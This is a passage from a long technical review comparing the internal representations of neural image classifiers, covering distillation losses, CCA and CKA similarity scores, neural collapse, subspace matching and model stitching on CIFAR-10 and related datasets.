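That case involves artificial data and two-dimensional embeddings, where the classes have to form a ring. The CIFAR-100 result comes from photographs and 50-dimensional embeddings, but the students' outputs there are far from the teachers'. The KL divergence is about 1.3 nats, and every group of students was about five percentage points less accurate than the teachers. The KL students still shared a good deal of linear structure with their teachers, though less than the other students did. Their m_CCA was 0.515, while the value for unrelated embeddings would be under 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 10,000 test images.

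The d_rep values support the same conclusion, but they are harder to interpret than the m_CCA values. On CIFAR-100, d_rep is 88 for the KL students, 4.6 for the students with the absolute loss and 0.66 for those with the squared loss. The last two groups have nearly the same logit distance and m_CCA, so something else must cause the sevenfold gap between them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the absolute loss leads to smaller singular values in the matrices L. For the synthetic data, the paper's two tables list different d_rep values for the KL students, 49.5 and 6.07, though in both tables the value is at least about 30 times that of the other students.

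### Bird attributes that survive or disappear

Nielsen and colleagues used the third dataset, SUB, to test whether the lost structure was useful. Each generated image shows one of 33 bird species with one of 33 attributes changed, such as the color of the crest. The teachers learned to recognize both the species and the attribute from a ten-dimensional embedding, but the students copied only the teacher's outputs for the species. The researchers then tested how well a linear classifier could read the attribute from each network's embeddings.

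| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | m_CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 0.03. The KL students name the species most accurately of the four, but almost no information about the attributes can still be read from their embeddings, which species accuracy alone would not reveal.

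Students can learn about attributes from species scores because the teacher's logits are linear functions of its embedding. If the embedding shifts when the crest changes color, the logits of the 33 species shift too, including those of species to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. The top probability hardly changes, so the shift has little effect on the KL divergence.

A theorem in the same paper makes this precise for a linear classifier that reads an attribute from the teacher's embeddings. If the unembeddings span the space, each of the classifier's weight vectors is a linear combination of them, so its scores are combinations of the teacher's logits. Applying the same combinations to the student's logits changes the scores by at most a constant times the difference in logits. The KL divergence between the two classifiers' outputs is then at most ½‖A‖² · d_logit², where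 A is now the matrix of combination weights and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the combinations need large weights, even a small logit distance can make the attribute hard to read from the student, which may partly explain why the logit students fall short of the teacher by 17 points or more.

For ordinary classifiers, the SUB result probably overstates how much a student loses by ignoring the teacher's scores for unlikely labels. The SUB teachers had a second task that forced them to store information irrelevant to the species. A network trained only on CIFAR-10's ten labels has no such task, so a student that ignores those scores might lose only noise. Nielsen and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that if the scores are meaningless, matching logits teaches the student to imitate meaningless behavior.

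They also varied the number of dimensions in the SUB students from two to ten, using a single teacher. The KL students reached the teacher's species accuracy with three dimensions, while the students that matched logits needed at least six. That fits the theory, because naming the species only requires giving the correct one the highest logit, whereas a student with too few dimensions can't reproduce logits that vary in ten directions. Extra dimensions didn't bring the KL students closer to the teacher. Their m_CCA fell as dimensions were added, and their attribute accuracy hardly improved. Part of the fall in m_CCA comes from the method, which compares a small student only with the part of the teacher's embedding that it matches best.

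### Whether the KL loss is responsible

These results suggest that minimizing KL divergence leaves the arrangement of the classes partly free, as one would expect from the theorem. But the experiments don't isolate that effect, because on the synthetic data and on SUB, the students that matched logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence. On the synthetic data, the KL divergence from the teacher was about 8 times as large for the KL students as for the students trained with the absolute loss, and 27 times as large as for those trained with the squared loss. The groups therefore differ in how well they copied the teacher's probabilities, not only in how they treated unlikely labels. A proper test would compare students at the same KL divergence from the teacher.

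It is surprising that a network trained on KL divergence should do worse in KL divergence, but the gradients suggest a reason. The slope of the KL loss with respect to one of the student's logits is p′(y | x) − p(y | x), the student's probability minus the teacher's. When both probabilities are close to zero, so is the slope, even if the logits are far apart. The slope of the squared logit distance is proportional to the difference in logits, so it doesn't vanish while the logits are far apart. Training on KL divergence may therefore nearly stop before the student has copied the teacher well.

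If so, longer training might help. The students on synthetic data trained for 250 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 1,500 for their teachers. On the synthetic data and on SUB, students have the same architecture as their teachers, so a student could in principle reach a KL divergence of exactly zero. By the identifiability theorem, it would then be linearly equivalent to its teacher. But the bounds in terms of τ would not guarantee any particular m_CCA if the KL divergence only fell from 0.05 to 0.005 nats.

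CIFAR-100 is the only one of the three datasets without this problem. Its KL students were slightly closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the other students were (1.29 nats against 1.33 and 1.32), but had a much lower m_CCA. A better match in KL divergence therefore can't explain the other students' higher similarity. The differences between the groups are also far larger than the reported uncertainties, although these understate the spread between individual students because they are uncertainties of a weighted average. Nielsen and colleagues average over the five teachers, giving more weight to those whose students vary less.

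### From students to independently trained networks

When two CIFAR-10 networks are trained independently, no part of the loss pulls their scores for unlikely labels together. The m_CCA of 0.77 or 0.99 for students that matched logits therefore doesn't apply to them.

The KL students are a closer analogy, since ordinary training also minimizes a KL divergence, the one from the correct labels. A teacher's probabilities also give the students some information that the dataset's labels lack, about which wrong labels are plausible. If the students can still end up with a different arrangement, agreement on labels alone probably can't prevent independently trained networks from doing the same.

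Something other than the outputs might prevent it, though. The networks share their training images and usually their architecture, and both could favor the same arrangement. Nielsen and colleagues note that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy, and mention the early phase of training as a possible cause. Their experiments can't separate these influences from the effect of copying, because they measure similarity only between students and teachers. The m_CCA between two independently trained teachers would show how much similarity arises without copying. On CIFAR-100, the difference in architecture and the teacher's earlier training on ImageNet may also have lowered every student's score.

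## Full-width CIFAR-10 networks compared by canonical correlation and kernel alignment

Researchers compared independently trained CIFAR-10 networks of ordinary width years before anyone trained the two-dimensional ones. Two of those studies strongly influenced later expectations. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues described such networks as "quite diverse" in their later layers. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues reported that networks trained from different seeds learn similar representations, layer by layer. Both teams used convolutional networks on the same images, and much of the disagreement comes from how they scored similarity.

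### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five networks, each network from a different seed. One group learned the true CIFAR-10 labels. For the other group, they randomly shuffled the labels once and gave all five networks the result, so a network could fit the training images only by memorizing them. Both groups reached a training loss near zero. The researchers then compared the networks in pairs, layer by layer, on the training images, measuring distance as 1 minus the projection-weighted mean of the canonical correlations.

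In the early layers, all the networks were equally similar, whichever labels they had learned. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than the memorizing networks. Two memorizing networks were no closer to each other than to one trained on true labels, even though they had learned the same label for every image.

The memorizing networks are full-width classifiers that agree on labels but differ in their internal representations. Their output probabilities were nearly identical on the training images. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels still had similar outputs. Morcos and colleagues concluded that each memorizing network had memorized in its own way.

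Random labels are an extreme case. Nothing in a picture connects it to a random label, so many different features work equally well, whereas with true labels, features that many pictures of a class share work better. But even the networks trained on true labels were well above zero distance from one another in their later layers, which led Morcos and colleagues to call them diverse.

They also trained 200 networks with the same architecture but different seeds and learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). When they compared the eighth layers, the networks formed five clusters that corresponded to learning rate. All the networks had similar training losses, and many had similar test accuracy. The clusters almost matched groups that an earlier study had found by deleting more and more filters and measuring how well each network still performed. Networks with similar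 losses therefore differed internally in a way that affected their behavior, at least when filters were deleted.

### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks from different seeds, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another network and counted how often that was the corresponding layer.

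| Similarity score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| CCA, mean correlation (m_CCA) | 1.4% |

With nine layers to choose from, random guessing would get about 11% right, so m_CCA did worse than guessing, probably because the layers differ greatly in size. The first layer has 16,384 units, enough for sizable chance correlations even with 50,000 images, so a narrow layer may correlate better with an unrelated wide layer than with its counterpart. Consistent with this explanation, m_CCA matched between 85% and 95% of layers in a second experiment on Transformer networks for translation, where all the layers had the same width.

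The 99.3% is strong evidence that corresponding layers have something in common, but it doesn't measure how much. A layer passes the test if it is more similar to its counterpart than to any other layer, even if the two aren't very similar. The test also can't show whether the classes have the same neighbors in both networks.

In the same paper, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers and different later ones, so the later layers depend more on which labels a network has to learn. Trained networks were also much more similar to each other than to untrained ones, so training accounts for some of the similarity. The first layer is a partial exception. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, put Kornblith's CKA between trained and untrained first layers at slightly above 0.8. In a ResNet-18 that they trained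 much longer, it was close to 1, so two first layers can evidently have a high CKA without having learned the same thing.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks with and without batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs during training. These networks were similar too, and differed most at the last convolutional layer. Because they differed in architecture as well as seed, the comparison doesn't show that changing only the seed has its largest effect at that layer.

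Two accurate networks could have a high CKA merely because both separate cats from trucks. The most informative check for this effect of class arrangement was to compute CKA on the images of one class at a time and average the ten results. The scores were similar to those for all images together, so the networks must also agree to some extent on which cats are alike, which the labels don't specify.

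### Why one study found diversity and the other similarity

Kornblith and colleagues also examined how many directions two networks share. In the 64-unit layer just before the scores, the networks shared about ten dimensions, mostly the directions of greatest variance.

The two kinds of score can differ widely for such a pair. Suppose, as an idealized case, that ten directions match perfectly and together hold 95% of the variance, split equally, while the other 54 directions are unrelated. Then m_CCA is below 0.2 because it counts all directions equally, while linear CKA is above 0.99 because it depends mostly on the directions with the most variance.

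Projection weighting brings the CCA score somewhat closer to CKA, as expected. When Morcos and colleagues used the plain mean instead, they still found that networks trained on true labels were more alike than memorizing ones, but they no longer saw the true-label networks become more similar in the last two layers. Noise in the plain mean apparently obscured part of the agreement.

Both studies can be right, because independently trained networks may share a few dominant directions and differ in many weak ones. Whether such networks count as similar depends on how they use the weak directions. If they barely use them to choose labels, the differences matter little for CIFAR-10, though they could matter for another task.

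### Wider networks are more alike

Both teams found that wider networks resemble each other more. Morcos and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.25 and 7 and trained five networks at each size. The average CCA distance fell from about 0.47 for the smallest networks to 0.28 for the largest. For untrained networks, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the effect comes from what wide networks learn.

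Expressed as similarities, the values for trained networks range from 0.53 to 0.72, compared with a baseline of 0.33 to 0.37 for untrained networks. The smallest trained networks are therefore only moderately more alike than untrained ones.

To keep the comparison fair, Morcos and colleagues always compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the last layer, which has 128 filters in the smallest network and 3,584 in the largest. They note that this should, if anything, make the wide networks look less similar than they are, since it leaves out most of their filters.

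They offer two possible reasons for the trend. One is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network succeeds because it contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. Larger networks would then be more likely to contain the same lucky subnetwork. The other comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which each unit is a random draw from a common distribution of functions. With enough units, two networks would both cover the same functions. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

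Wider networks were also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate width from accuracy. The correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96, meaning that networks with more similar representations tended to be more accurate. The distances were computed on training images. If the narrow networks also fitted nearly all of their training images, disagreement about labels alone is less likely to explain why their representations differed.

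Nielsen and colleagues also varied width in a synthetic experiment. They drew 20,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution in the plane and divided the plane into pie slices, giving opposite slices the same label. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, using twenty seeds for each width, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. As width increased, the average and spread of d_LLV between networks fell, and their representations became more similar as measured by d_SVD. They found the same trend with 4, 6, 10 and 18 labels.

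The accuracy threshold removed more narrow networks than wide ones. With six labels, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks passed, compared with all 20 of the widest. With 18 labels, the reported results start at a width of 64, where only ten networks passed. Since the discarded networks were the least accurate, including them would probably have made the narrow groups look even less alike. However, the remaining networks could still differ in accuracy, which may explain part of this trend as well.

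| Study | What became wider | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Every layer, including the last | CCA distance fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Every layer, including the last | CKA approached 1, in early layers sooner than in later ones |
| Nielsen and colleagues | The hidden layers only | d_LLV and d_SVD both fell |

The middle column matters because "width" can mean the width of the hidden layers or the number of embedding dimensions. In the experiment of Nielsen and colleagues, the embeddings had two dimensions at every hidden width, so the classes always had to form a ring. Wider hidden layers still made the networks more alike. But wide hidden layers can't be sufficient on real photographs, because the ten CIFAR-10 networks with two-dimensional embeddings arranged the classes in different orders even though they used a ResNet-18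 with hidden layers of the usual width.

In the other two studies, the last layer grew along with the rest, so their results don't show whether networks become more alike because of the extra embedding dimensions or only because of the extra hidden units. A direct test would keep the hidden layers of a ResNet-18 the same width and vary only the embedding, from two dimensions up to 512, with enough seeds at each size to compare the scores.

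### What the theory leaves open above nine dimensions

The identifiability theorem and the theorem about pairs of models with a small KL divergence but dissimilar embeddings both assume at least M + 1 labels, where M is the embedding dimension. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so neither theorem covers embeddings with more than nine dimensions, such as the 512-dimensional embeddings of a ResNet-18.

The spare dimensions can hold anything the unembeddings ignore, such as a picture's brightness in one network and the amount of blue in another. In the worst case, two networks with identical outputs would share nine directions and have nothing in common in the other 503. Their m_CCA on the 10,000 test images would be about 0.2, mostly from chance correlation, since the nine shared directions contribute less than 0.02.

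Nielsen and colleagues suggest extending their results with a theorem by Marconato and colleagues that identifies models only up to a looser relation than linear equivalence. That would also allow comparisons between networks with different numbers of dimensions.

None of this shows what training puts into the spare dimensions. If it fills them with arbitrary features, full-width networks could differ even more than narrow ones. If it leaves them nearly empty, the nine directions that affect the outputs may be the only ones to compare. Research on the late stages of training supports the second possibility, at least for training images.

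### Neural collapse

Many classifiers reach a point where they label every training image correctly. Training usually continues, because the loss can still fall as the network becomes more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the embeddings during this period. They found that the embeddings approach a simple geometric pattern, which they called neural collapse and described by four properties:

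- The embeddings of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- After one subtracts the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and are as far apart as those two conditions allow.
- The unembedding of each label points in the same direction as the mean of its class.
- The network gives each image the label of the nearest class mean.

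The second property means that the class means form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle. For ten classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and the ten means span only nine dimensions. Since the embedding of every training image lies at one of these means, the embeddings don't vary in the other 503 of a ResNet-18's 512 dimensions.

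A collapsed network therefore looks very different from a ring. In a regular simplex, every class is equally far from every other, so there are no neighbors to exchange. Papyan and colleagues point out that a fully collapsed network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than any other. Neither network C nor network D in the cat example could have fully collapsed, because one preferred "dog" to "truck" and the other preferred "truck" to "dog".

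### Why the order of the classes stops mattering

When the class means of two networks both form a regular simplex, a rotation or reflection and a change of scale are enough to align them, whatever the order of the classes. Papyan and colleagues write the standard simplex for ten classes as the columns of

M* = √(10/9) · ( I − J/10 )

where I is the identity matrix and J is a ten-by-ten table of ones. A network's class means are then αUM*, where the number α sets their size and the matrix U places the simplex somewhere in the 512-dimensional space without distorting it, so that UᵀU = I.

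Now let a second network assign the classes to the corners in some other order. Its class means are α′U′M*P, where P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the columns. Reordering the rows and columns of I or J in the same way changes nothing, so M*P = PM*. It follows that

α′U′M*P = α′U′PM* = (α′/α) · U′PUᵀ · ( αUM* )

The matrix U′PUᵀ rotates or reflects the first simplex, and the factor α′/α scales it, so each class mean lands on the second network's mean for the same class.

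The definition of neural collapse allows any rotation and any scale. The comparison between two networks is an inference from that definition, and it holds exactly only if both have collapsed completely. In that case, linear CKA is 1, and so is m_CCA when computed on the nine directions in which the embeddings vary.

Because the unembeddings point along the class means, they turn in the same way as the embeddings. The two networks' scores can then differ only in overall scale, which makes one network more confident than the other. If their confidence is also equal, their output probabilities match on every training image. Swapping class clusters, which made two-dimensional networks dissimilar, therefore has no effect on a pair of fully collapsed full-width networks.

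### How far collapse goes on CIFAR-10

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network, including a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, one of their seven datasets. They trained each network for 350 passes through the data, with weight decay and without cropping, flipping or otherwise varying the images. For each kind of network, they tried 25 learning rates and kept the one with the lowest final test error. They treated the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, because mislabeled images can keep a network from reaching 100%.

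During training, the lengths of the class means became more equal, the angles between them approached the values for a regular simplex, and the variation within classes shrank. These trends approach a limit that no finite training run reaches. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, a 2024 paper on removing hidden backdoors from classifiers, notes in its review of earlier work that collapse begins before the terminal phase and progresses gradually, so one can't simply sort networks into collapsed and uncollapsed.

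Any comparison therefore depends on how long the networks trained. The two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks trained for about 13 passes through the data, those of Morcos and colleagues for 100, and those of Papyan and colleagues for 350. Sharon and Dar trained for up to 4,000 passes and found that representations can keep changing after a network fits its training images perfectly.

The memorizing networks suggest that a training loss near zero isn't enough to produce complete collapse. If two networks that had learned the same labels had collapsed completely, their embeddings of the training images would have been the same up to rotation and scale. Instead, their later layers differed as much as those of networks trained on different labels. This doesn't contradict collapse, which concerns only the last layer, but it shows that layers close to the output can differ greatly even when the training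 labels agree completely.

Collapse is less complete on new images. The 2022 paper *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to illustrate what it calls a failure of test collapse. It also describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training images accompanied worse performance on test images. A network that mislabels some test images cannot collapse all of them onto the correct class means, because under the nearest-mean rule a mislabeled image lies closer to a wrong mean than to the right one.

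Label disagreements alone can noticeably lower the similarity scores. Two full-width networks could arrange the ten class means identically and place every test image exactly on one of them. If they agree on 90% of the images, use all labels equally often, and spread their disagreements evenly over the classes, all nine canonical correlations are (10 × 0.9 − 1)/9, or 0.89, and linear CKA is the square of that, 0.79. The entire reduction comes from images that the networks assign to different classes, so a CKA of 0.79 between real networks wouldn't by itself suggest that they arrange the classes differently.

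### Where full-width networks can still differ

If the class means are nearly a regular simplex, most of the difference between two networks has to be elsewhere, such as within the classes. The representation of a truck that looks a bit like a ship might be shifted toward the ship mean in one network and toward the automobile mean in another. This would resemble the permuted rings on the scale of individual images, and it could happen even if the class means lined up perfectly. The within-class scores of Kornblith and colleagues suggest that networks represent such images fairly similarly, at least in the directions with the most variance.

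Networks may also differ in their weak directions, which Kornblith's networks mostly didn't share. Under full collapse, these directions would have no variance on the training images, but in a real network they have some, and test images may vary along them more than training images do. A new classifier trained on the embeddings for another task, such as telling old cars from new ones, might rely on these directions. It could then work well with one network and poorly with the other, even if both labeled CIFAR-10 equally well.

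The earlier layers are the least constrained, because neural collapse does not describe them and the identifiability theorem covers only the embeddings and unembeddings. Nielsen and colleagues write that extending their analysis to earlier layers would first require identifiability results for intermediate representations, which they call an open problem. Two networks could therefore have almost the same last layer but compute it differently, as the learning-rate clusters in the eighth layer of Morcos's networks suggest.

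## Matching features and exchanging layers between networks

Two studies of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds give opposite impressions of how similar the networks are. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for groups of units that compute the same things in both networks and found hardly any in most convolutional layers. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, and the error rose by at most three percentage points. They concluded that such networks have "essentially equivalent internal representations". Both methods work at any layer, not only the embedding.

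### From single units to groups of units

Two networks would match most closely if every unit in one had a counterpart in the other. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for such counterparts in networks trained on ImageNet. They paired units one to one, predicted single units from a few units of the other network, and clustered the units of both networks. Networks trained from different seeds shared some core features but not some of the rarer ones.

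Wang and colleagues found these techniques somewhat heuristic and replaced them with a single definition. A unit's activation vector lists its outputs over all the images. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole filter, so the list also covers positions in the image. The span of a group of units is the set of all weighted sums of their activation vectors. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so if two groups have the same span, either could supply it with the same inputs.

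Exactly equal spans are too much to expect from separate training runs, so the definition has a tolerance ε. A group X in one network and a group Y in the other form an ε-approximate match if

dist( z_x, span(Y) ) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every unit x in X, and dist( z_y, span(X) ) ≤ ε‖z_y‖ for every unit y in Y.

Here z_x is the activation vector of x, and dist is the distance to the nearest point of the span. With ε = 0.5, up to a quarter of each vector's squared length may lie outside the other network's span.

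Merging two matches always gives another match, because adding units to a group can only enlarge its span. There is therefore one largest match, called the maximum match, that contains all the others. The algorithm for finding it starts with all the units of both networks. It deletes the units of one network that the remaining units of the other can't reproduce within the tolerance, then does the same in the other direction, and repeats until nothing changes. The similarity score is the share of all units that remain.

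For example, suppose that wheels, sky, grass and water are four uncorrelated features of equal strength, and that two networks, E and F, each have a layer of three units:

| Step | Units left in E | Units left in F |
|---|---|---|
| Start | wheels, sky, grass | wheels, sky + water, sky − water |
| Delete from E what F can't reproduce | wheels, sky | wheels, sky + water, sky − water |
| Delete from F what E can't reproduce | wheels, sky | wheels |
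| Delete from E again | wheels | wheels |

The sky unit passes the first check because F can produce sky by averaging its last two units. But each of those two units also contains water, which E lacks, so the algorithm deletes both. F can then no longer reproduce sky, so the algorithm deletes the sky unit too. Two of the original six units remain, which gives a score of 0.33 for any ε below 0.71. The m_CCA of the same pair is 0.67 because the networks share two of their three dimensions.

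### How little matched on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained five networks of each architecture, with accuracies between 91% and 95%, and averaged the score over all pairs. The scores varied little from pair to pair but a great deal with depth:

| Layers | Maximum match | Explanation by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Near the input | Relatively high | Filters there have few parameters, so their outputs fill a space of few dimensions |
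| Most convolutional layers | Very low, almost zero in deep networks | The networks may learn different intermediate patterns |
| Near the output | Sometimes high | Accurate networks have to produce nearly the same outputs |

They also looked for simple matches, meaning matches that don't break down into smaller ones. Even near the input and output, where the overall score was higher, almost no single unit or small group of units had a counterpart in the other network.

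The scores are surprisingly low for networks that Kornblith's team found, a year later, to be similar layer by layer. Part of the reason is that each unit either matches or doesn't. In the idealized pair from the comparison of CCA and CKA, ten shared directions hold 95% of the variance and everything else is unrelated. If every unit draws on the shared directions in that proportion, 5% of its squared length is missing from the other network, and its relative distance is √0.05, or about 0.22. The score is then 1 at ε = 0.25, where every unit matches, and 0 at ε = 0.2, where none do, even though linear CKA is above 0.99. A score near zero therefore means that most units contain something the other network can't reproduce, though it may be only a small part of each unit.

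Untrained networks also matched each other to some extent, which Wang and colleagues attributed to their weights coming from the same random distribution. The score therefore reflects more than what networks learn. The researchers were unsure how to interpret their result, and ended by asking whether the networks had learned completely different representations or whether subspace matching was the wrong measure.

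### Joining two networks in the middle

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 to test whether one network can use what another has computed. One network, the sender, contributes its early layers, and another, the receiver, contributes its late layers. Both stay frozen while a small stitching layer between them is trained. The stitching penalty is the test error of the combined network minus that of the receiver.

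For convolutional networks, the stitching layer is usually a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the channels at every position of the image by the same matrix. It can recombine features but can't move them to other positions. A stitching layer is necessary because hidden units have no fixed order. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested two CIFAR-10 architectures without one. The average cross-entropy between the combined network's outputs and the receiver's was 4.69 for one architecture and 6.99 for the other, far worse than the 2.30 of a uniform guess.

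Bansal and colleagues trained two networks of each architecture: ResNet-18s of normal, half and double width, a 164-layer ResNet, a small five-layer network and a vision transformer. They stitched each pair at many depths, and the error always stayed close to that of the original networks. This was also true when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images.

The stitching layer might itself compute the features the receiver needs. To check this, they stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained receiver. The penalty was high when many of the layers came from the untrained network, so the stitching layer can't replace missing features. But the penalty was low when only the first few layers did, so a low penalty there is weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. High CKA between first layers is weak evidence too, because it also occurs between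 trained and untrained networks.

Some of their other senders differed from the receiver in more than the seed. One was a ResNet-18 trained on unlabeled CIFAR-10 images using SimCLR. Its CKA with an ordinary network ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, yet the penalty never exceeded three points. Another sender was trained only to tell animals from objects, and the first half of its layers worked as well in a ten-class receiver as the receiver's own. Layers from a sender trained on completely random labels did not work as well as the receiver's own.

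Csiszárik and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. They used a ResNet-20 and Tiny-10, the small network from Kornblith's experiments, and trained the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's output probabilities. Averaged over ten runs, the combined ResNet-20 was almost as accurate as the receiver at most depths. It did worst when stitched right after the first convolutional layer, but still had 80% of the receiver's accuracy there. They treat these accuracies as lower bounds, since training may not find the best stitching layer. Like Morcos's and Kornblith's teams, they found that wider networks were more compatible.

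### How both results can be right

Networks E and F would produce both results. F can supply E's later layers with exact wheel and sky features, but not with grass. If those layers hardly use grass, the stitching penalty is close to zero, even though only a third of the units match. Bansal and colleagues consider this leniency an advantage. They point out that adding 1,000 random units to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, while a stitching layer can discard the random units.

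An exact match between two whole layers is a stricter condition than a zero penalty for exchanging them. If the layers' spans are equal, some matrix reproduces the receiver's activations exactly, so the penalty must be zero. But the penalty can also be zero when the spans differ, if the later layers don't use part of their input.

Csiszárik and colleagues tested both standards on the same networks. They trained a stitching layer on the outputs, and they also computed the least-squares matrix that best reproduces the receiver's activations, without using the labels. The least-squares matrix worked at almost every layer of Tiny-10 and in part of the ResNet-20. At several other layers, its accuracy collapsed where the trained stitching layer succeeded. When they trained the least-squares matrix further, its fit to the receiver's activations got worse as the outputs improved.

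They also stitched a ResNet to itself and trained the stitching layer to lower the CKA between the original and the transformed activations without losing accuracy. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, CKA averaged 0.92 after stitching ResNets from different seeds.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines the distinction formally. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the task that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task that depends only on the input, but the reverse does not hold. In the paper's experiments, stitching accuracy was also often high when representational similarity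 was low. Functionally similar representations can differ greatly on CIFAR-10, because a label with ten possible values carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of information, and a layer can encode far more about a photograph.

Their definition also requires stitching to work in both directions. If F's later layers depend on water and E's don't depend on grass, F's early layers can replace E's but not the other way around. Bansal and colleagues observed a similar asymmetry with width, where early layers from a wider network improved a narrower one but not the reverse.

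At the embedding, the condition becomes so weak that the receiver hardly matters. Suppose the stitching layer multiplies the sender's embedding f(x) by a matrix T and adds a vector b. The score of label y is then

( T f(x) + b )ᵀ g(y)

where g(y) is the receiver's unembedding. If the receiver's nine shifted unembeddings are linearly independent, as one would expect in a full-width network, T and b can produce the output probabilities of any linear classifier on f(x). Stitching at this point amounts to training a new linear classifier on the sender's embeddings. The penalty measures how well a linear classifier can separate the sender's classes, and how the receiver arranges them makes no difference.

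### Stitching networks that rely on different cues

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing a representation that happened to give similar results but differed from the one the receiver normally gets.

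Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that certainly relied on different information. They placed handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, then trained one ResNet-18 to name the digit when the color was random and another to name the color when the digit was random. They then stitched the color network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always appeared on the same color. At every depth they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

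Smith and colleagues then removed the digits altogether, in case some information about shape had survived in the color network's layers. They trained a sender on plain colored images and stitched it into a receiver trained only on gray digits. The combined network classified the colors with 100% accuracy at every depth, compared with 99% for the receiver on its own digits. In another test, they replaced the sender with ten random vectors with some noise around each, and this worked too.

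With larger ResNet-50 networks, success depended on the depth:

| Stitching point | Clustered noise into an ImageNet network | ImageNet pictures into a birdsong network |
|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Before block 3 | 96.6% | 25.0% |
| Before block 5 | 100% | 75.6% |
| Before the output layer | 100% | 88.4% |
| Receiver on its own task | 76.1% | 78.0% |

The senders in the last column were the early layers of an ImageNet network, and the pictures came from ten classes. Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds largely because the sender has already sorted the inputs into clear clusters, whatever it used to sort them. Consistent with this, accuracy dropped when they added more noise around the random vectors. This also follows from the argument about the embedding, since a linear classifier can easily separate tight clusters in enough dimensions.

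This weakens Bansal and colleagues' conclusion more than their measurements. Their CIFAR-10 networks learned from the same kind of photographs, so they may well use the same cues, but networks that use different cues could have had equally small penalties. The penalties do establish that each sender's layers contained enough information for the receiver to recover the label. The middle layers offer the best evidence of anything beyond that, because an untrained sender fails there and the sender's classes are not yet as well separated as at the end.

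### Adding the sender's blind spots to the test

In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) accept the criticism but want to repair stitching. They think ordinary stitching fails because it doesn't account for which differences between images each network ignores.

The method changes the images that train the stitching layer. For each training image x, it starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the sender's activations at the stitching point are nearly the same as for x. The resulting image x′ may look nothing like x. The stitching layer then learns to reproduce the receiver's response to x′. If the receiver also ignores the differences between x and x′, it responds to x′ as it would to x, and the stitching layer learns the usual mapping. Otherwise the layer learns a wrong mapping, and the combined network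 disagrees with the receiver on real test images.

For the colored digits, x′ might have the right color but no recognizable digit. The color network would treat it like the original, while the digit network would give it an arbitrary label, so the stitching layer would have no consistent mapping to learn.

The method needs the receiver's responses as training targets. Training on the dataset's labels, as Bansal's and Smith's teams did, wouldn't work because x′ would keep the label of x however the receiver responded. Athanasiadis and colleagues think that matching only the output probabilities may be too loose, and that matching only the activations at the stitching point may be too strict. As a compromise, they propose matching the receiver's activations at every layer from the stitching point to the one before the output.

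They tested these variants with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes at low resolution. They report that the new method distinguishes networks that rely on different cues, even where ordinary stitching had made them look alike. Using the new method, they also found less similarity than earlier studies had between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes.

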